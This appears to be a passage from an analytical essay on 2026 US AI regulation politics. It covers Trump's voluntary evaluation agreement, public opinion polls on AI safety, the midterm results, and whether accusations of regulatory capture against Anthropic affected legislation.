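President Trump responded to the companies' calls for regulation with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and about 20 senior technology executives agreed that independent parties would evaluate AI models and that the companies would meet regularly to develop good practice. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the agreement created no binding federal rules. Amodei welcomed it but still wanted binding rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

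The accord was awkward for advocates because it endorsed outside evaluation, which the industry had resisted for years, but let the president claim he had dealt with the problem. It resembles the nominal supervision that Olney predicted for the railways. That comparison would be unfair if the evaluators published critical findings and the companies acted on them, but after two months nobody could know whether that would happen.

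Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces". MeriTalk reports that he later said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI, and promised to work with states that wanted the wealth it would bring.

### What the polls asked

The public was much less divided than the activists. Three polls from the autumn come closest to the questions in this dispute: a Reuters/Ipsos survey (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*); Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); and an AP-NORC survey (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press). The table shortens their questions.

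| Poll | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, ending 20 September | 1,277 US adults, online | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or silent |
| Reuters/Ipsos | The same | Is it more important to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of the world? | 73% safely, 23% ahead |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | US adults | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
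| Quinnipiac | The same | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | 24% a lot or some, 74% not so much or not at all |
| Quinnipiac | The same | What should American companies do about powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated? | 30% stop, 47% slow down; 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one |
| AP-NORC, 8 October | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

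According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*, the Reuters/Ipsos survey has a margin of error of three percentage points, so its majorities are too large to be due to chance.

None of these questions describes compulsory testing before release. The closest is Quinnipiac's question on independent safety standards, which mentions slower development as a drawback but not higher prices, fewer open-weight models or a stronger position for the largest companies. People who heard the arguments against compulsory testing might answer differently. Support for a slowdown also depends on the wording. Quinnipiac offered four speeds, and 77% chose stopping or slowing. Reuters/Ipsos let people say they were unsure, and 55% called a slowdown good.

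Quinnipiac found that 74% of people have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 86% want independent standards, so at least 60% must hold both opinions (74 + 86 − 100 = 60). People who allege capture count on distrust of the companies, but that distrust evidently does not make most Americans oppose regulation. Distrust of Anthropic is at least as natural a reason to want somebody else to check its models as to oppose regulation.

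The public was concerned about China, but less than politicians often assume. El Balad reports that 69% in the Quinnipiac poll thought it important to keep competing with China, while 81% put safety ahead of leading the race for innovation. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half said competing with China should be a high priority for the government, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

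### The midterms and the next Congress

Bracy's *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will control the committees and their subpoenas from January 2027. The companies' pledges and the capture dispute probably decided few votes. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer puts high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption first in explaining the result. Those who did vote on AI often had data centres in mind, and at least 38 jurisdictions approved bans or restrictions on them. In an NBC exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but that result does not distinguish fear of rogue models from concern about electricity bills.

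Newton judges that political committees opposing AI regulation got almost nothing for their money. That makes it less politically risky for a legislator to support a testing bill, whatever voters' reasons were.

Hashim predicted that Congress would pass a bill on frontier models in the first months of 2027 and that Trump might even sign it. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* is more cautious, because Trump keeps his veto, most bills will need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats disagree about licensing, liability and taxes. It predicts that hearings will come first and that bipartisan bills such as the Frontier Act have a better chance of passing than most. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours. Senator Maria Cantwell, whose framework includes independent audits before release, is likely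 to chair the Senate Commerce Committee.

The law firm's caution seems better founded than Hashim's prediction, because the election did not remove the obstacles behind that caution. A serious accident could quickly remove some of them.

### Whether the charge changed policy

No federal testing law passed in 2026. To blame the capture charge, one would have to show that decision-makers acted on it and that a law would otherwise have had a good chance of passing.

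There is some evidence for the first part. In October 2025, a year before Amodei's essays, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" while he was advising the White House on AI. In August 2026, after leaving that role, he attacked a plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. He predicted that models would queue for approval like drivers at a licensing office. But he also said that China would win, so the capture charge was one of several reasons he gave.

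Trump has publicly given other reasons for opposing a slowdown. He has said that China might gain an advantage, Ortutay and Sanders report, and has praised the riches that AI would bring. China's position makes his concern about losing an advantage harder to answer. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September call as "fearmongering", according to Hot Air, which also argues that no Chinese laboratory would admit Western auditors. Even a president who believed Amodei's warnings and trusted his motives could refuse to bind American companies alone.

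Federal pre-emption, the overriding of state laws, explains much of what happened in Congress. House Democrats took only hours to reject the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, which included a three-year freeze on state laws, and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). These opponents wanted more regulation than the draft offered, while technology companies wanted relief from differing state rules, so each side had a reason to reject the other's compromise. Companies also lobbied heavily, and the House was in recess from September until after the election.

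A rough comparison of bills does not support the idea that suspicion of helping Anthropic was the decisive reason some failed. If it were, bills without the laboratories' support should have done better. Nobody can plausibly call Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill or the Sanders–Casar ban a gift to Anthropic, and neither has become law. California's SB 53 passed with Anthropic's open endorsement. However, these bills differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

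The capture charge probably gave opponents of regulation an argument that appealed to people who dislike big companies, and it may have made Republicans less willing to break with the president. There is no good evidence that it blocked a law that would otherwise have passed. It is more likely to have contributed to the exemption of open-weight models from the voluntary tests, though that link is also unproven.

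### How advocates changed, and what critics conceded

The charge has more clearly affected how advocates argue and what they propose. Several now judge Anthropic by its lobbying, much as its opponents do. On 8 October, before the leak, Hashim's newsletter quoted Yoshua Bengio in a headline: "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies." But researchers who leave can no longer see unreleased models or argue against a launch from inside.

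Safety groups have gone less far in refusing company money. METR takes no payment from the companies for its evaluations, but Public First Action accepted Anthropic's July donation during the public argument about capture. A group that refused such gifts would have less to spend against opponents willing to take company money.

Exemptions for small developers predate the 2026 dispute, but supporters now raise them early in their arguments. Amodei wrote in November that the regulation Anthropic had supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". He and Trahan also defend people's right to sue, as Erickson wanted. Both concessions would reduce the harm to newcomers if Congress wrote them into law.

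Exemptions for startups have won over few of the critics who fear the regulator. Hot Air dismissed Amodei's assurance about smaller companies, and The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) still asked on 3 December who would benefit most from his rules. Such exemptions were never likely to satisfy people who mainly object to a federal agency approving software, or to a law that China would ignore.

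Critics who want stronger rules have offered more support, but with conditions. Bullock called the November essay "very good" and said he would again regard Anthropic as a basically good actor if it put significant resources behind a federal bill of that kind, though he predicted that the company would not. According to Common Dreams, he proposed that somebody write the bill Amodei describes and then let Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.
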